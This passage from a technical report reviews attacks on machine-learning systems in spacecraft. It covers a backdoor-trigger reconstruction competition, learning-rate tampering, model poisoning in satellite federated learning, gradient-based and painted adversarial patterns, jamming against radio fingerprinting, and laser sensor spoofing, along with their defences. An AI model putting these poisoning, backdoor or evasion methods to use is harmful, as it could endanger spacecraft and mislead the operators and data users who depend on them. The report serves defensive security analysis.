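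The teams had to reconstruct each trigger without seeing the poisoned data. This imitates a safety inspection of a new model whose training data is unavailable, perhaps because a subcontractor trained the model or because it learned on board. The teams received the clean data, the clean model and the 45 copies. They also knew how long the triggers were and that the models would repeat them.

The score was the average error over a trigger's 225 values (75 steps in three channels). Each error was expressed as a fraction of the trigger's range and capped at 1. Thirty of the 45 models counted towards the final ranking.

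| Entry | Average error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 |
| Organisers' example method | 0.150 |
| Third place | 0.057 |
| Second place | 0.051 |
| First place | 0.044 |

The all-zero entry scored fairly well because most triggers affected only one of the three channels, so most of the correct values were zero. Half the teams beat it, and about a third beat the organisers' method, many by reusing a program one participant had shared.

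The organisers obtained details from seven of the 14 best teams, and all seven had searched for a pattern that produced a strong response and reappeared in the forecast. The winning program started from 35 simple shapes, such as steps and square waves, and refined the best one through small changes. If a guess is close enough to the real trigger, the backdoor may produce an even closer copy in the forecast, so the program adopted that copy as its next guess and repeated the process. Finally, it set to zero any channel with a negligible response. The program took 13 hours to process all 45 models. The second-placed program, which bred and mutated 100 starting patterns over 50 generations, needed only one hour, but it smoothed its answers and so blurred a trigger made of random, rapid oscillations that the winner recovered well.

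These results show that an inspector can recover some triggers in detail from the model alone. They are much weaker evidence that an inspector could tell whether a model has a backdoor at all. Only one of the 45 models, number 37, had no backdoor, and many teams found it puzzling. The second-place team set its answer for that model to zero by hand after its search failed to converge. One clean model is too few to estimate how often these methods would raise a false alarm. A real inspector also would not know the trigger's length or that the forecast would repeat the trigger, and Kotowski and colleagues concede that the winning methods would scale badly without this information.

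### A learning rate turned up

In the navigation experiment by Thummala and colleagues, a simulation on the ground, the attacker changed a training setting without supplying false data. The team used sensor readings from a suborbital flight of New Shepard, Blue Origin's reusable rocket, which had carried precision-landing sensors for NASA. A regression model, which predicts a number, estimated one component of the vehicle's change in velocity from its other velocities and angles. The model learned by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a few examples and moves the parameters a step in the direction that reduces the error. The malware raised the learning rate, η, which sets the size of the step, to between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model.

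| Version | Learning rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 0.001 | about 0 |
| Unattacked | 0.05 | 3 × 10²² |
| Unattacked | 0.1 | 1.28 × 10²⁴ |
| Unattacked | 0.5 | 3.46 × 10²⁴ |
| Attacked | 0.62 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Attacked | 0.80 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Attacked | 0.85 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Attacked | 0.90 | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |

A model with a single parameter shows where such numbers come from. Suppose the parameter is a distance *d* from its best value and the slope of the error there is *a* × *d*, where *a* measures how steeply the error rises. Each step subtracts η × *a* × *d*, where η is the learning rate, and leaves a distance of (1 − η*a*) × *d*. If *a* is 4 and η is 0.1, the factor is 0.6, and after ten steps less than 1% of the original distance remains. If η is 0.9, the factor is −2.6, so each step overshoots the best value and lands 2.6 times as far away on the other side. After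 ten steps, the distance is about 14,000 times the original. Training settles only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a learning rate below 0.5 when *a* is 4. A model with many parameters has a different steepness in each direction, and the steepest direction limits the learning rate.

At a learning rate of 0.05, the squared error already corresponds to a typical error of more than 100 billion, in whatever units the data use, so a model with that setting would have been useless even without an attack. Among the published settings, only 0.001 gave a working model, so it is the one to compare with the attacked versions. At higher rates, the exact sizes of the errors mean little, and the error at 0.85 is even lower than at 0.80. The experiment shows that changing one training setting can ruin a model, but the published results are prediction errors, and the predictions were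 not tested in a simulated landing.

This was model tampering and the landing data remained sound, so an operator who restored the learning rate and retrained on the same data would recover a working model.

The attacker needs enough access to rewrite the spacecraft's storage, and an intruder with that access can simply delete or replace the model. Thummala and colleagues expect attackers with command access to prefer such blunt methods to subtle ones. One possible advantage of changing the learning rate is that a wrong number in a settings file may look like a mistake. But a model with errors this large would fail even a cursory test before it took control of anything. Weights that made the vehicle misjudge its speed by a few per cent would be much more dangerous.

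### Models that satellites train together

Schmitt and Lacoste (2025), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Security for Space AI Systems?*, compare three ways to train a model for a constellation. In a centralised system, satellites send telemetry to the ground, which trains and runs the model. In a distributed system, satellites also send telemetry, but the ground sends weights back and the satellites run the model on board. In federated learning, each satellite keeps its telemetry, trains its own copy of the model and shares only the changes to it. Schmitt and Lacoste consider the federated design more secure, but their experiments measured accuracy and delay and included no poisoning attacks. Keeping data on board removes one place where an attacker could alter it. The shared changes can still leak information about the data, and each participating satellite gains some influence over the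 shared model.

In each round of federated learning, a server on the ground or on another satellite sends the current model to the participating satellites. Each satellite trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is a set of changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, often by averaging them, and sends out the new model.

An attacker who controls one satellite can use what *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) calls data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the satellite's training data and lets it train normally. In model poisoning, which this report classes as model tampering, the attacker writes the satellite's update directly. This requires deeper access, because the attacker must run code on the satellite or forge its messages, but the update does not have to resemble anything that training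 would produce. Suppose nine honest satellites send updates that would raise a parameter by 1, and a tenth sends −19. The average is −1, so the parameter falls even though nine of the ten updates would have raised it. Wang (2026), in *On-Orbit Space AI*, points out that a single participant can plant a backdoor in this way while the model still appears to do its job.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that gives extreme updates less influence. One such rule takes the median, which is still +1 for the ten updates above. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and a rule called Krum selects the update that most resembles the others. *FractalNet-Based Heterogeneous Federated Learning for Orbital Edge Intelligence in Satellite Mega-Constellations* (2026) tested a trimmed mean in a simulated constellation, where some high-orbit satellites sent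 reversed updates for the model's lower layers and plausible ones for the upper layers. When 10% of the high-orbit satellites were compromised, the attack succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with more than 40% under two ordinary methods. When 30% were compromised, it succeeded 31.4% of the time. The defence relied on updates from about 450 low-orbit satellites as a reference for honest values, which a small constellation would not have.

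Attackers can also adapt to these rules. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that keep every value within the range of honest updates and still steer the combined model in the wrong direction. An outlier filter has difficulty detecting these attacks, just as an alarm has difficulty detecting an attacker who stays just below the alarm limit.

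Robust rules also require malicious satellites to be a minority of the participants in each round, who may be only the few satellites currently in contact. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) gives a formula for how often this condition fails. If 10 of 100 satellites are malicious and five random ones take part in each round, the formula gives a malicious majority in about 0.7% of rounds. The chance of at least one such round in 100 independent rounds is about 49%. Krum's usual guarantee requires at least 2*f* + 3 participants for *f* malicious ones, so with five satellites it fails when two or more are malicious, which happens in 7.7% of rounds.

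Maric and Abbas stress that an attack can still fail after a guarantee has lapsed. Real contacts are not random, because satellites in neighbouring orbits tend to appear together, and an attacker could wait for a round with few honest participants. The obvious remedy is to combine updates only when enough satellites have reported, but this adds delay in a system where contacts are already rare.

If the server doesn't wait, it has to accept late updates, and honest ones can then look malicious. Suppose the best value for a parameter is 10. A satellite downloads the model when the value is 4, calculates that it should rise by 6, and loses contact. Meanwhile, other satellites bring the value up to 9. When the late update arrives, it would push the value to 15. An attacker who wanted the value to be 15 could send exactly the same update. Lin and colleagues warn that harmful updates can easily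 pass for delayed, honest ones. Satellites also see different parts of the Earth, so an honest update from one that mostly photographs ice may look odd. An update corrupted by radiation can also resemble one that an attacker has altered.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, also note that a server that accepts updates one at a time has no others from the same moment to compare them with. In their method, the server compares each update with the same participant's previous one and discards it if it has changed unusually sharply, given how much the shared model has changed in between. The server then uses the other participants' past updates to estimate what they would all have sent, and takes the median.

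They tested this on ordinary image collections with 50 participants, 20% of them malicious. On one standard collection, the strongest general attack raised the error rate from 23% to 35% with the defence, and from 22% to 86% without it. A common backdoor attack succeeded 3% of the time with the defence and every time without it. These results are good, but the simulation chose participants at random and limited delays to ten rounds, whereas orbits make some satellites late repeatedly. The method also rejects any update whose change is in roughly the top fifth of those seen so far, so it will discard some honest ones.

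### Provenance checks, testing and rollback

Provenance checks establish where data or a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Typically, the supplier calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the recipient verifies both. The checks matter most for models trained before launch, because an attacker can alter them on the ground without access to the uplink. They are hardest to apply to commercial components, whose buyers may not be able to see the code or learn how the supplier trained the model. A valid signature proves only which key was used to sign a file, so it would not expose an intruder with stolen credentials or a genuine photograph of a scene staged to mislead the model.

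Satellites can save time by checking one another when they cannot reach the ground. *A Sharded Blockchain-Based Secure Federated Learning Framework for LEO Satellite Networks* (2024) proposes that satellites compare one another's models, group similar ones to find suspicious outliers, and check the combined result too. In the FractalNet simulation, fingerprints and a limit on update size caught about 94% of the updates corrupted by radiation. A fingerprint would not catch an update that a compromised satellite had falsified before calculating the fingerprint.

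Testing a new model before release should catch crude sabotage like the raised learning rate, but is unlikely to find a backdoor unless the test data contain the trigger. Wang recommends sending an update to a few satellites first, monitoring their telemetry, and automatically restoring the previous version if performance falls. This limits the damage from a bad update, but a backdoor may stay dormant throughout the trial.

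Rollback works only if the stored version is older than the attack. In the alarm example, the attacker raised the limit from 23 to 26.8 over five rounds of retraining, and going back one version would lower it only to 25.9. To restore the original limit, the operator would have to keep all six versions and work out when the false readings began. The operator would also have to remove those readings from the archive, or the next retraining would raise the limit again.

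## Evasion of onboard perception

Signature checks and stored backups do not protect against evasion, because the attacker changes only the model's input. The change is sometimes too small for a person to see, even when comparing the original and altered images.

### How a small change adds up

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a model sorts grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has *d* = 10,000 inputs, and labels an image cloudy if the sum is above zero. For simplicity, every weight has the same size, *w*, but some are positive and some are negative.

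An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight by a small amount, ε, and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by ε*w*, so all *d* changes raise it by ε*dw*. Random noise of the same strength is equally likely to brighten or darken each pixel. Most of these changes cancel out, typically leaving the equivalent of about √*d* changes in one direction, so the noise shifts the score by about ε√*d*·*w*. The attacker's change is therefore √*d* times as effective, a factor of 100 here.

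If *w* and ε are both 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the chosen change adds 1 to the score, while the noise moves it by about 0.01 in either direction. For a clear image with a score of −0.5, the chosen change switches the label to "cloudy", but the noise does not. The noise would need to be 100 times stronger to have the same effect, with swings as large as the whole range from black to white.

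A neural network is not linear, but it behaves almost as if it were when the changes are small enough, and each pixel then has a slope that plays the part of a weight. The fast gradient sign method uses these slopes:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*)

Here *x* is the original image, *x′* is the altered one, and *J* measures the model's error. The gradient, ∇*J*, gives how fast the error rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attack uses only the sign of each value in the gradient, so it changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error.

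Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, so this is a white-box method. It also requires the correct output, which researchers have in their test data but an attacker in orbit would have to estimate. The method doesn't let the attacker choose the direction of the error. A pose estimator outputs a position and an orientation rather than a class label, so the method makes those values less accurate. An attacker who wanted a servicing spacecraft to estimate a distance of 12 metres instead of 10 would have to set 12 metres as the target and change the pixels to bring the estimate closer to it.

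### Digital, physical and transferred attacks

*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (Du, Law and colleagues, 2021) divides these attacks by access. A digital attack alters a stored image, for instance in a memory buffer, so it requires access to the spacecraft's computer. A physical attack alters the scene and requires no intrusion, but the change has to work despite camera blur and differences in light, angle and distance. Shining light into the lens counts instead as sensor spoofing.

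An attacker can also develop either kind of attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the spacecraft's model. Thummala and colleagues argue that spacecraft once had some natural protection because each had its own carefully tuned software. They expect transferred attacks to become more likely as teams train models on similar datasets and build on the same open-source flight software.

The gradient method calculates a new change for every image. Malware using it on a spacecraft would have to run the network forwards and backwards on each frame before passing it on, and the onboard computer has little spare capacity. An attacker can avoid this by preparing one pattern that works on many images. A pattern painted on the ground has to work on many images too, because it can't change between satellite passes.

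### A painted pattern that reads as cloud

Du and colleagues tried to make a cloud filter discard clear pictures. They rebuilt CloudScout, the network designed for the CubeSat Phi-Sat-1, from its published description and trained it on Sentinel-2 images. The network uses three of Sentinel-2's 13 spectral bands, two at the blue end and one in the near infrared. The rebuilt network labelled about 95% of the test images correctly.

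The pattern is meant to be painted on the ground. The team measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light, corrected the readings for sunlight, and used a program to choose a paint mixture for each of the pattern's 10,000 squares. The program placed the pattern in 2,000 clear scenes at random positions and angles, varied its brightness, and adjusted the mixtures to maximise the network's confidence that cloud was present. In some versions, it also kept each mixture close to a single real paint or matched the pattern's visible colours to the surrounding land. This colour matching is possible because blue is the only band that the network and the visible-light picture share.

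Each square is 20 metres wide, so the pattern measures 2 by 2 kilometres. The team then tested it on 400 other clear scenes.

| Pattern | Clear scenes still labelled clear |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any colours, including ones no paint can produce | 3% |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 12% |
| Mixtures close to single paints | 19% |
| The same, camouflaged for hills | 28% |
| The same, camouflaged for desert | 37% |
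| Four smaller patterns close together, with the same total area | 62% |
| Four smaller patterns far apart, with the same total area | 87% |

In the final stage of training, an image counted as cloudy only if cloud covered more than 70% of it. The pattern covers less than 4% of the image, so the network would be wrong to call the image cloudy even if the pattern looked exactly like cloud. However, the comparison is with unpainted scenes, so it doesn't show how many images a plain white square of the same size would have changed to cloudy.

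Du and colleagues ran the whole test in software on the ground. They lacked a satellite to photograph a painted field and the budget to paint four square kilometres, although they note that some airports and solar farms are larger. They call the attack white-box because they knew everything about the network, but the network was their own copy. Phi-Sat-1 has a different camera, and its model has different weights, so the pattern would be a transferred attack against the real satellite. Whether it would transfer is an open question.

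### Rendezvous and landing

A wrong pose estimate can cause a collision during docking. Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems*, compared three ways of causing such an error. The first applies the gradient method in small steps, recalculating the gradient at each one. The second trains another network to generate the changes, and the third uses optimisation to search for the best change. Optimisation produced the most effective changes. All three are digital attacks because they change the pixels of finished images. Thummala and colleagues point out that the study did not run them in simulated flight software.

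Wang and colleagues showed in a simulated rendezvous that an attack could make a spacecraft miss its target point. They also tested the gradient method on photographs. In a laboratory, a robot arm moved a camera towards a one-ninth scale model of the satellite Jason-1, and the team digitally altered the 2,250 resulting images. The attack greatly increased the error in estimated position, and alterations with an ε below 0.05 did more harm than in the simulation. The error in orientation typically stayed below one degree at every strength. The weakest alteration never caused a miss in the simulation, but the results on photographs suggest that it may matter more with a real camera.

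The simulated approach also left out most of a spacecraft's physics. The guidance rule that Wang and colleagues published calculates the chaser's next position directly from the estimated one, with no mass, thrusters or delay, so a wrong estimate takes effect at once. A real spacecraft would respond more slowly, which might make brief attacks less harmful.

The experiment closest to a physical test comes from the same university and is summarised in ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), where GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control. The team calculated a pattern with the gradient method and projected it onto the mock-up for the camera to photograph. A detector trained to recognise altered images was right 80% of the time, compared with 96% for digital changes. The summary does not report how far the projected pattern shifted the pose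 estimate. The experiment therefore shows that detection is harder when the change passes through a real camera, but not that a pattern on a satellite's surface can make another spacecraft miss.

The project also simulated a Mars landing. Three agents trained by reinforcement learning controlled the lander in turn, one above 400 metres, one from 400 down to 30 metres, and one for the final descent. Their only input was computer-generated camera images. Without an attack, they landed softly in all 300 test runs. When the team changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, the lander still touched down safely every time. Larger changes could prevent a safe landing. The team did not test this system on real images.

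None of these studies reports an attack on flight hardware.

### Noise in the Perseverance footage

The landing experiment by Thummala and colleagues used footage of the Perseverance rover's descent. The malware replaced each pixel's brightness *x* with a value drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean *x*. The new value typically differs from the original by about √*x*, so a pixel with a brightness of 100 changes by about 10. The classifier had marked craters with more than 50% confidence in the original frames but could not identify them in the noisy ones. The paper gives no error rate for the whole clip.

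This is a weak test of evasion, mainly because the noise does not depend on the model. As the linear example shows, noise can be far less effective than a chosen change of the same strength. Failure on noisy frames shows that a classifier is sensitive to poor image quality, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would withstand a change designed to mislead it. A better test would compare noise with a gradient-based change of equal strength on the same frames. Thummala and colleagues say that they chose noise for simplicity and that gradient-based changes would be harder for operators to see.

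The assumed access also makes the test less informative. Malware that can rewrite frames on the software bus might be able to repeat an old frame, send a blank one or change the classifier's answer. Such an attacker has a reason to be subtle only if someone checks the images. Random noise hides craters but doesn't let the attacker choose where the lander goes. The experiment still counts as evasion because the malware altered the input to defeat the classifier, but the same noise would have degraded the images for any program that used them.

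The classifier was also a stand-in for the rover's real landing system, Terrain Relative Navigation. The experiment does not show that the real system contained a learned classifier. That system is generally described as matching descent images to a map made from orbit, on which engineers had already marked the hazards. The result is therefore not evidence of a weakness in Perseverance.

Future landers may well use learned crater detectors. *Deep Learning-Based Lunar Crater Terrain Relative Navigation* (2026) tests one on synthetic images made from a lunar map. The software matches the detected craters to a global database, and a Kalman filter uses the matches to estimate the spacecraft's position and velocity. In a system like this, noise that hid every crater would leave the lander with only its inertial sensors, whose small errors add up over time. Sending the lander to the wrong place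 would be harder, because false or displaced craters would have to match the database and agree well enough with the filter's earlier estimates.

### A radio model on the ground

In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) designed a jamming signal to mislead a model, so it counts as evasion. Many older satellites send messages without cryptographic protection, so an attacker with a suitable radio can imitate them. To detect imitations, a fingerprinting model on the ground analyses small irregularities that each transmitter's electronics leave in its signal. The model in this study, SatIQ, checks messages from the Iridium communications satellites. It reduces the opening of each message to a fingerprint and accepts the message if the fingerprint is close enough to that of a stored example from the same transmitter.

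The team used the model's weights to calculate a jamming signal that would push the fingerprints of genuine messages away from the stored examples. They trained the signal on up to 100 messages at once so it would also work on new ones. They also shifted its phase at random because a real jammer could not line up its waves exactly with the satellite's.

With the model set to accept 95% of genuine messages when there was no jamming, the shaped signal made it reject half of them at between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the satellite signal's power (−40 to −30 decibels). In earlier work, random noise needed just over half the satellite signal's power (−2.7 decibels) for the same result, so the shaped signal needed roughly 500 to 5,000 times less power. In the linear example, noise needs 100 times the amplitude of a chosen change, or 10,000 times the power, so the measured advantage is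 similar but somewhat smaller.

A second attack did not require SatIQ's weights. When an attacker records a genuine message and replays it, their own radio adds its fingerprint to the signal. The team trained one network to cancel this fingerprint and another to detect the attempts, then transferred the attack to SatIQ. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects messages equally often. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. Over an emulated rural channel with a clear line of sight, the rate rose from 26% for a simple replay to 40%. In an emulated city with no line of sight, it hardly changed.

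These experiments used recorded Iridium messages, real radios connected by cable, and a device that imitates the distortions of a radio channel, with no transmission over the air.

Both attacks are evasion, but not of onboard perception, because the signal enters through the radio channel and the harm appears at a ground station. They would belong fully in this category if a satellite used such a model to check the commands it receives. The attacker would then have to reach the satellite's receiver, and the defender would have much less computing power. *SATversary* also includes a data poisoning attack that gradually replaces the stored examples until the model accepts the attacker's radio. It works much like the drifting alarm limit.

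### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training adds altered inputs with correct labels to the training data. Most of the extra computation happens on the ground before launch, where each altered image requires at least one extra gradient calculation. The finished model is no larger and uses no more power. Shigol and colleagues suggest this defence for satellites, but a model trained to resist one kind of alteration may still be vulnerable to another. Khadka and colleagues considered existing and emerging defences for pose estimation and concluded that the models remained vulnerable.

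A larger network is not a reliable defence. Du and colleagues doubled the size of their cloud detector in two ways and designed a new pattern for each version. The patterns still made the detectors mislabel 62% and 75% of the clear scenes, compared with 81% for the original network.

Input checks are meant to detect an altered image before the spacecraft acts on it. Wang and colleagues built a detector that calculates how much each of 1,000 values inside the pose estimator contributed to each of its nine outputs. A second network then looks for unusual patterns in these contributions. Using internal values avoids a similar calculation for hundreds of thousands of pixels. The team thinks this could make the check fast enough for real use, but that expectation is not based on a measured time on a flight computer.

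On the laboratory photographs, the detector was right every time when ε was 0.1 or more, 98.4% of the time at 0.05 and 90.4% at 0.01. Wang and colleagues report an average of 96.29%, although a simple average of their five results is 97.8%. In the simulation they report 99.21%, a rate at which the detector would be wrong about 20 of the 2,500 frames in an approach. These errors include both missed attacks and false alarms. An operator could reduce the false alarms by requiring several warnings in a row, but this would give the attacker a few frames without a response. In one simulated case, five strongly altered frames at a distance of 10 metres were enough to make the chaser miss.

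Detectors also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. In the ESA project's Mars simulation, the better of two detectors was 97.9% accurate when the attack continued until landing. Its accuracy fell to 92.9% when the attack lasted only 30 steps and left the lander in situations that the detector had not seen in training. Smailes and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they used their attack-detecting network as a defence. Its equal error rate was 0.4% for replays from the kind of radio used in training and 15.9% for replays from a different kind. The original SatIQ model had a rate of 7.7% for replays from the different kind of radio, although it had not been trained to detect attacks.

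Comparing several measurements gave the best result in any of these studies. Du and colleagues rebuilt their cloud detector to use all 13 bands instead of three, and it still labelled 96% of the clear scenes correctly when they attacked it with a new pattern designed against it. They suggest that paint can't easily imitate cloud in every band at once. The 13-band detector was slightly less accurate on ordinary images and needed more than four times as much input data, which would require a more capable computer on board.

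All 13 bands come from the same camera, so an intruder with access to the stored images could alter them together. Readings from a separate laser rangefinder would be harder to alter in the same way, and would also help the spacecraft navigate after an alarm. The ESA project did not examine in depth how a spacecraft would do that. A servicer that can no longer rely on its camera 30 metres from a client satellite needs another way to measure the distance, or enough room and fuel to back away.

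## Manipulated sensor inputs

A laser rangefinder can back up a servicing spacecraft's camera only if the rangefinder's readings are true. Sensor spoofing falsifies such readings and can mislead any software that relies on them, whether or not it contains a learned model.

### Where spoofing ends and evasion begins

An attack is spoofing if the sensor reading is false, and evasion if the attacker chose the input to exploit a model's errors. A reading is false if it misrepresents whatever the software treats it as describing. For example, when a laser shines into a camera, the camera accurately records the light that reaches it, but the reading is false because the picture no longer shows the scene in front of the camera.

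Evasion and spoofing can occur separately. A pattern painted on the ground that causes a cloud filter to mislabel an image is evasion alone, because the camera records the pattern correctly. A laser that makes a sun sensor measure the Sun's position incorrectly is spoofing alone if a fixed formula, rather than a machine learning model, converts the reading into a direction.

A laser pattern shone into a navigation camera can be both spoofing and evasion. Suppose a servicing spacecraft's neural network estimates the distance to a client satellite. If the laser adds a convincing false outline of the client to the image, the attack is spoofing, because it could also fool a person or a conventional program. If the attacker calculates the pattern from the network's weights, the attack is also evasion, and the pattern may look like meaningless speckle to a person. Glare that hides the client is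 jamming.

Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, tested both versions on Earth with an ordinary projector. They aimed it from the side, because a projector pointed straight at the camera would block the object it was meant to alter, and used lens flare, the faint ghosts that appear when bright light bounces between a camera's lenses. One attacker knew only the type of camera and projected a shrunken picture, such as a stop sign, which is spoofing. The other also knew the classifier's parameters and calculated a pattern that would produce a chosen label, which combines spoofing and evasion. Success rates reached 100% at short range. They fell sharply with distance for the first attacker, and knowledge of the classifier helped most when the projected pattern was coarse.

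The pattern gets coarser with distance because the camera's lens catches less of the projected picture. Man and colleagues could place about 32 by 32 projector pixels in a ghost at 1 metre. With the same equipment, this would shrink to about 3 by 3 at 10 metres. An attacker near a servicer would need a much narrower beam and would have to keep it aligned while both spacecraft moved.

A report of an attack that uses a calculated light pattern should label it as both an adversarial example and sensor spoofing, because the two call for different defences. Adversarial training may make a network robust to speckle, but a network that processes a false picture correctly still gets the wrong distance. Reviews of attacks on vehicles and robots, such as *From bits to atoms* (2026), usually list the two categories separately, which works for most other attacks.

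### From the scene to the operator

An attacker can falsify information at several points between the scene and the people who use the data:

| Step | Example | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signal | A laser changes the output of a sun sensor | Laboratory |
| Sensor | Malware inside a sensor adds or removes objects | A ground vehicle |
| Data bus | Another component sends messages in a star tracker's name | Satellite simulator |
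| Model | Gradient-based changes to an image mislead a pose estimator | Simulation and laboratory photographs |
| Ground | False images replace those that a satellite sent down | Copy of NASA's ground software |

A lidar maps its surroundings by timing reflected laser pulses. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) put dormant malware in one, with technical help from the vendor. On an autonomous vehicle, a coded flash of light from about 30 metres away activated the malware, which deleted an obstacle from the lidar's data. The vehicle then drove into the obstacle. The attack resembles a backdoor because a trigger activates hidden behaviour, but that behaviour was in the sensor rather than in a model, so any program that used the data would have missed the obstacle.

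In a spacecraft, as in other vehicles, the software that processes a false sensor reading may filter it out or make it worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, traced how sensor errors pass through the software of cars, ground robots and drones. In one of their examples, an attacker struggles to make a lidar report a false car less than 5 metres ahead, which would cause immediate hard braking. A false car farther away is easier to create. If it appears to move steadily, the prediction software may predict that it will enter the vehicle's path and trigger the braking anyway.

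### The sensors an attacker might reach

Cyr and colleagues listed the sensors on a typical satellite, suggested an attack on each and estimated how sophisticated the attack would have to be:

| Sensor | Use | Possible attack | Expected sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star or horizon tracker | Attitude | Add false stars or a false horizon | High |
| Sun sensor or other light sensor | Attitude | Change the apparent direction of the Sun | Moderate |
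| Inertial unit | Attitude | Use light to create a false rotation | High |
| Solar cell | Power | Disturb the power system or reduce its efficiency | Low |
| Temperature sensor | Thermal control | Heat one area | Low |
| Pressure sensor | Propulsion | Change the apparent state of the propellant | High |
| Camera | Payload | Hide or alter objects in images | High |

These expectations come from a position paper with no experiments of its own. The low ratings also go to attacks that give the attacker little control. Heating a panel is simpler than drawing false stars, but the temperature sensor then reports a real temperature. This is spoofing only if the software treats the reading as the temperature of something else, such as the whole battery.

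Light can affect even inertial units and pressure sensors, which are not designed to detect it, by heating their parts or creating currents in their electronics. Cyr and colleagues consider the small silicon sensors in modern satellites especially vulnerable because their moving parts have so little inertia, but they concede that research on laser attacks against such sensors is limited.

Most of these sensors work without machine learning. Sending a false Sun direction to a conventional attitude controller is a conventional attack, however serious. It becomes an attack on a machine-learning model if, for instance, the attacker shapes the readings so that a learned fault detector accepts them as normal.

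### How much light reaches the satellite

Whether a laser can spoof a sensor in orbit depends first on its intensity when it arrives. At the centre of an ideal beam in empty space, the intensity is:

*I* = (2*P* / π*w*²) / (1 + (*z* / *z*ᵣ)²), with *z*ᵣ = π*w*² / λ

Here *P* is the laser's power, *w* is the beam's radius where it leaves the optics, *z* is the distance and λ is the wavelength. The beam stays roughly parallel up to the Rayleigh length, *z*ᵣ, and spreads steadily beyond it. Far beyond it, in the far field, the intensity falls with the square of the distance. A satellite in geostationary orbit is 35,786 kilometres up, so a beam from directly below is (35,786 / 500)², or about 5,100, times weaker there than at 500 kilometres.

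This ratio holds for a narrow beam. A beam with a radius of 10 centimetres and a wavelength of one micrometre has a Rayleigh length of about 31 kilometres, and both satellites are far beyond that distance. At the same wavelength, a beam with a radius of 1 metre has a Rayleigh length of about 3,100 kilometres, so it has barely spread at 500 kilometres and the ratio is only about 130. Wide optics therefore help most against distant satellites. Two American laser weapon programmes, ALPHA and MIRACL, used beam directors a few metres across.

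Cyr (2023), in *Characterizing Laser Signal Injection*, measured how much light an attack might need. The target was a CubeSat sun sensor that finds the Sun by comparing the currents from three photodiodes set at slight angles to one another. Cyr used a bright torch in place of the Sun and shone blue, green or red laser light on the sensor from one side. Green had the greatest effect. Cyr concluded that if the Sun was shining directly on the sensor, an attacker would need laser light about as intense as sunlight.

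Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. By the formula, the 10-centimetre beam would need about 5.4 kilowatts to match it at 500 kilometres and about 28 megawatts in geostationary orbit. Companies already sell kilowatt lasers for welding and cutting, so power alone does not rule out an attack on a low satellite. But several other obstacles remain:

- **Aiming.** At 500 kilometres the beam would be about 3 metres across, and the satellite would be moving at more than 7 kilometres a second. A station on the ground would have it in view for only minutes, and the satellite's own body might hide the sensor.
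- **Timing.** Jamming needs only enough light, while spoofing needs the right amount at the right moment. Powerful lasers are hard to control this precisely, and many pulsed lasers need time to cool and recharge.
- **Atmosphere.** Air absorbs and scatters the beam, turbulence makes it wander and flicker, and a very powerful beam heats the air in its path, which spreads it further.

In Cyr's formula, the average loss to turbulence depends on the ratio of the beam's width to the atmospheric coherence width, which is roughly the distance across which light waves stay in step after passing through the air. If the coherence width is 10 centimetres, turbulence weakens the narrow beam about sevenfold, so it needs some 36 kilowatts at 500 kilometres. The 1-metre beam is weakened by a factor of about 260 at geostationary distance, which removes much of its advantage. Adaptive optics, which continually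 correct for the air's distortions, could recover some of the loss. An attacker in space would avoid the atmosphere but would have less power and smaller optics.

The evidence for such attacks comes almost entirely from the ground. Cyr and colleagues put the longest demonstrated range for sensor spoofing on Earth at under 100 metres, although Cyr also describes tests on microphones in a 110-metre corridor. An attack at 500 kilometres would need several thousand times that range. *Sun sensor calibration algorithms* (2025) found that few people have studied the digital sun sensors used on many satellites, even in the laboratory. The military research that Cyr and colleagues cite shows lasers jamming or damaging satellite sensors, which isn't the same as controlling their output. *How Earth Observation Companies Stay Ahead of the Cyber Threat* (Waterman, 2023) quotes the radar-imaging company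 Capella Space on radio interference with its GPS and imaging data, which is evidence of interference in orbit but not of spoofing.

### False fires in NASA's data

NASA's satellites Terra and Aqua send their images down without encryption or authentication so that scientists can set up their own receivers. NASA's FIRMS service uses the images to map fires for users in more than 160 countries. *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) examines an attack in which someone near a ground station transmits a stronger signal carrying altered images, so that the receiver decodes those instead.

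Researchers altered two infrared channels in archived data from the 2015 California fires and fed the result into a laboratory copy of NASA's processing software, at the point where a receiver would deliver its data. They did not transmit to a real receiver. The software accepted the altered data and mapped fires that had never happened. Adding a fire took some care, because the software checks that each one is hotter than its surroundings and is not on water. Removing fires was much easier, since it only required making the infrared readings nearly uniform. In another test, data packets of an unexpected length crashed the software.

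Salkield and colleagues estimate that the radio equipment would cost less than $1,000, but they leave a test with a real dish to future work. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the processing software accepts its input without verifying it, but weaker evidence that an attacker could deliver false images by radio.

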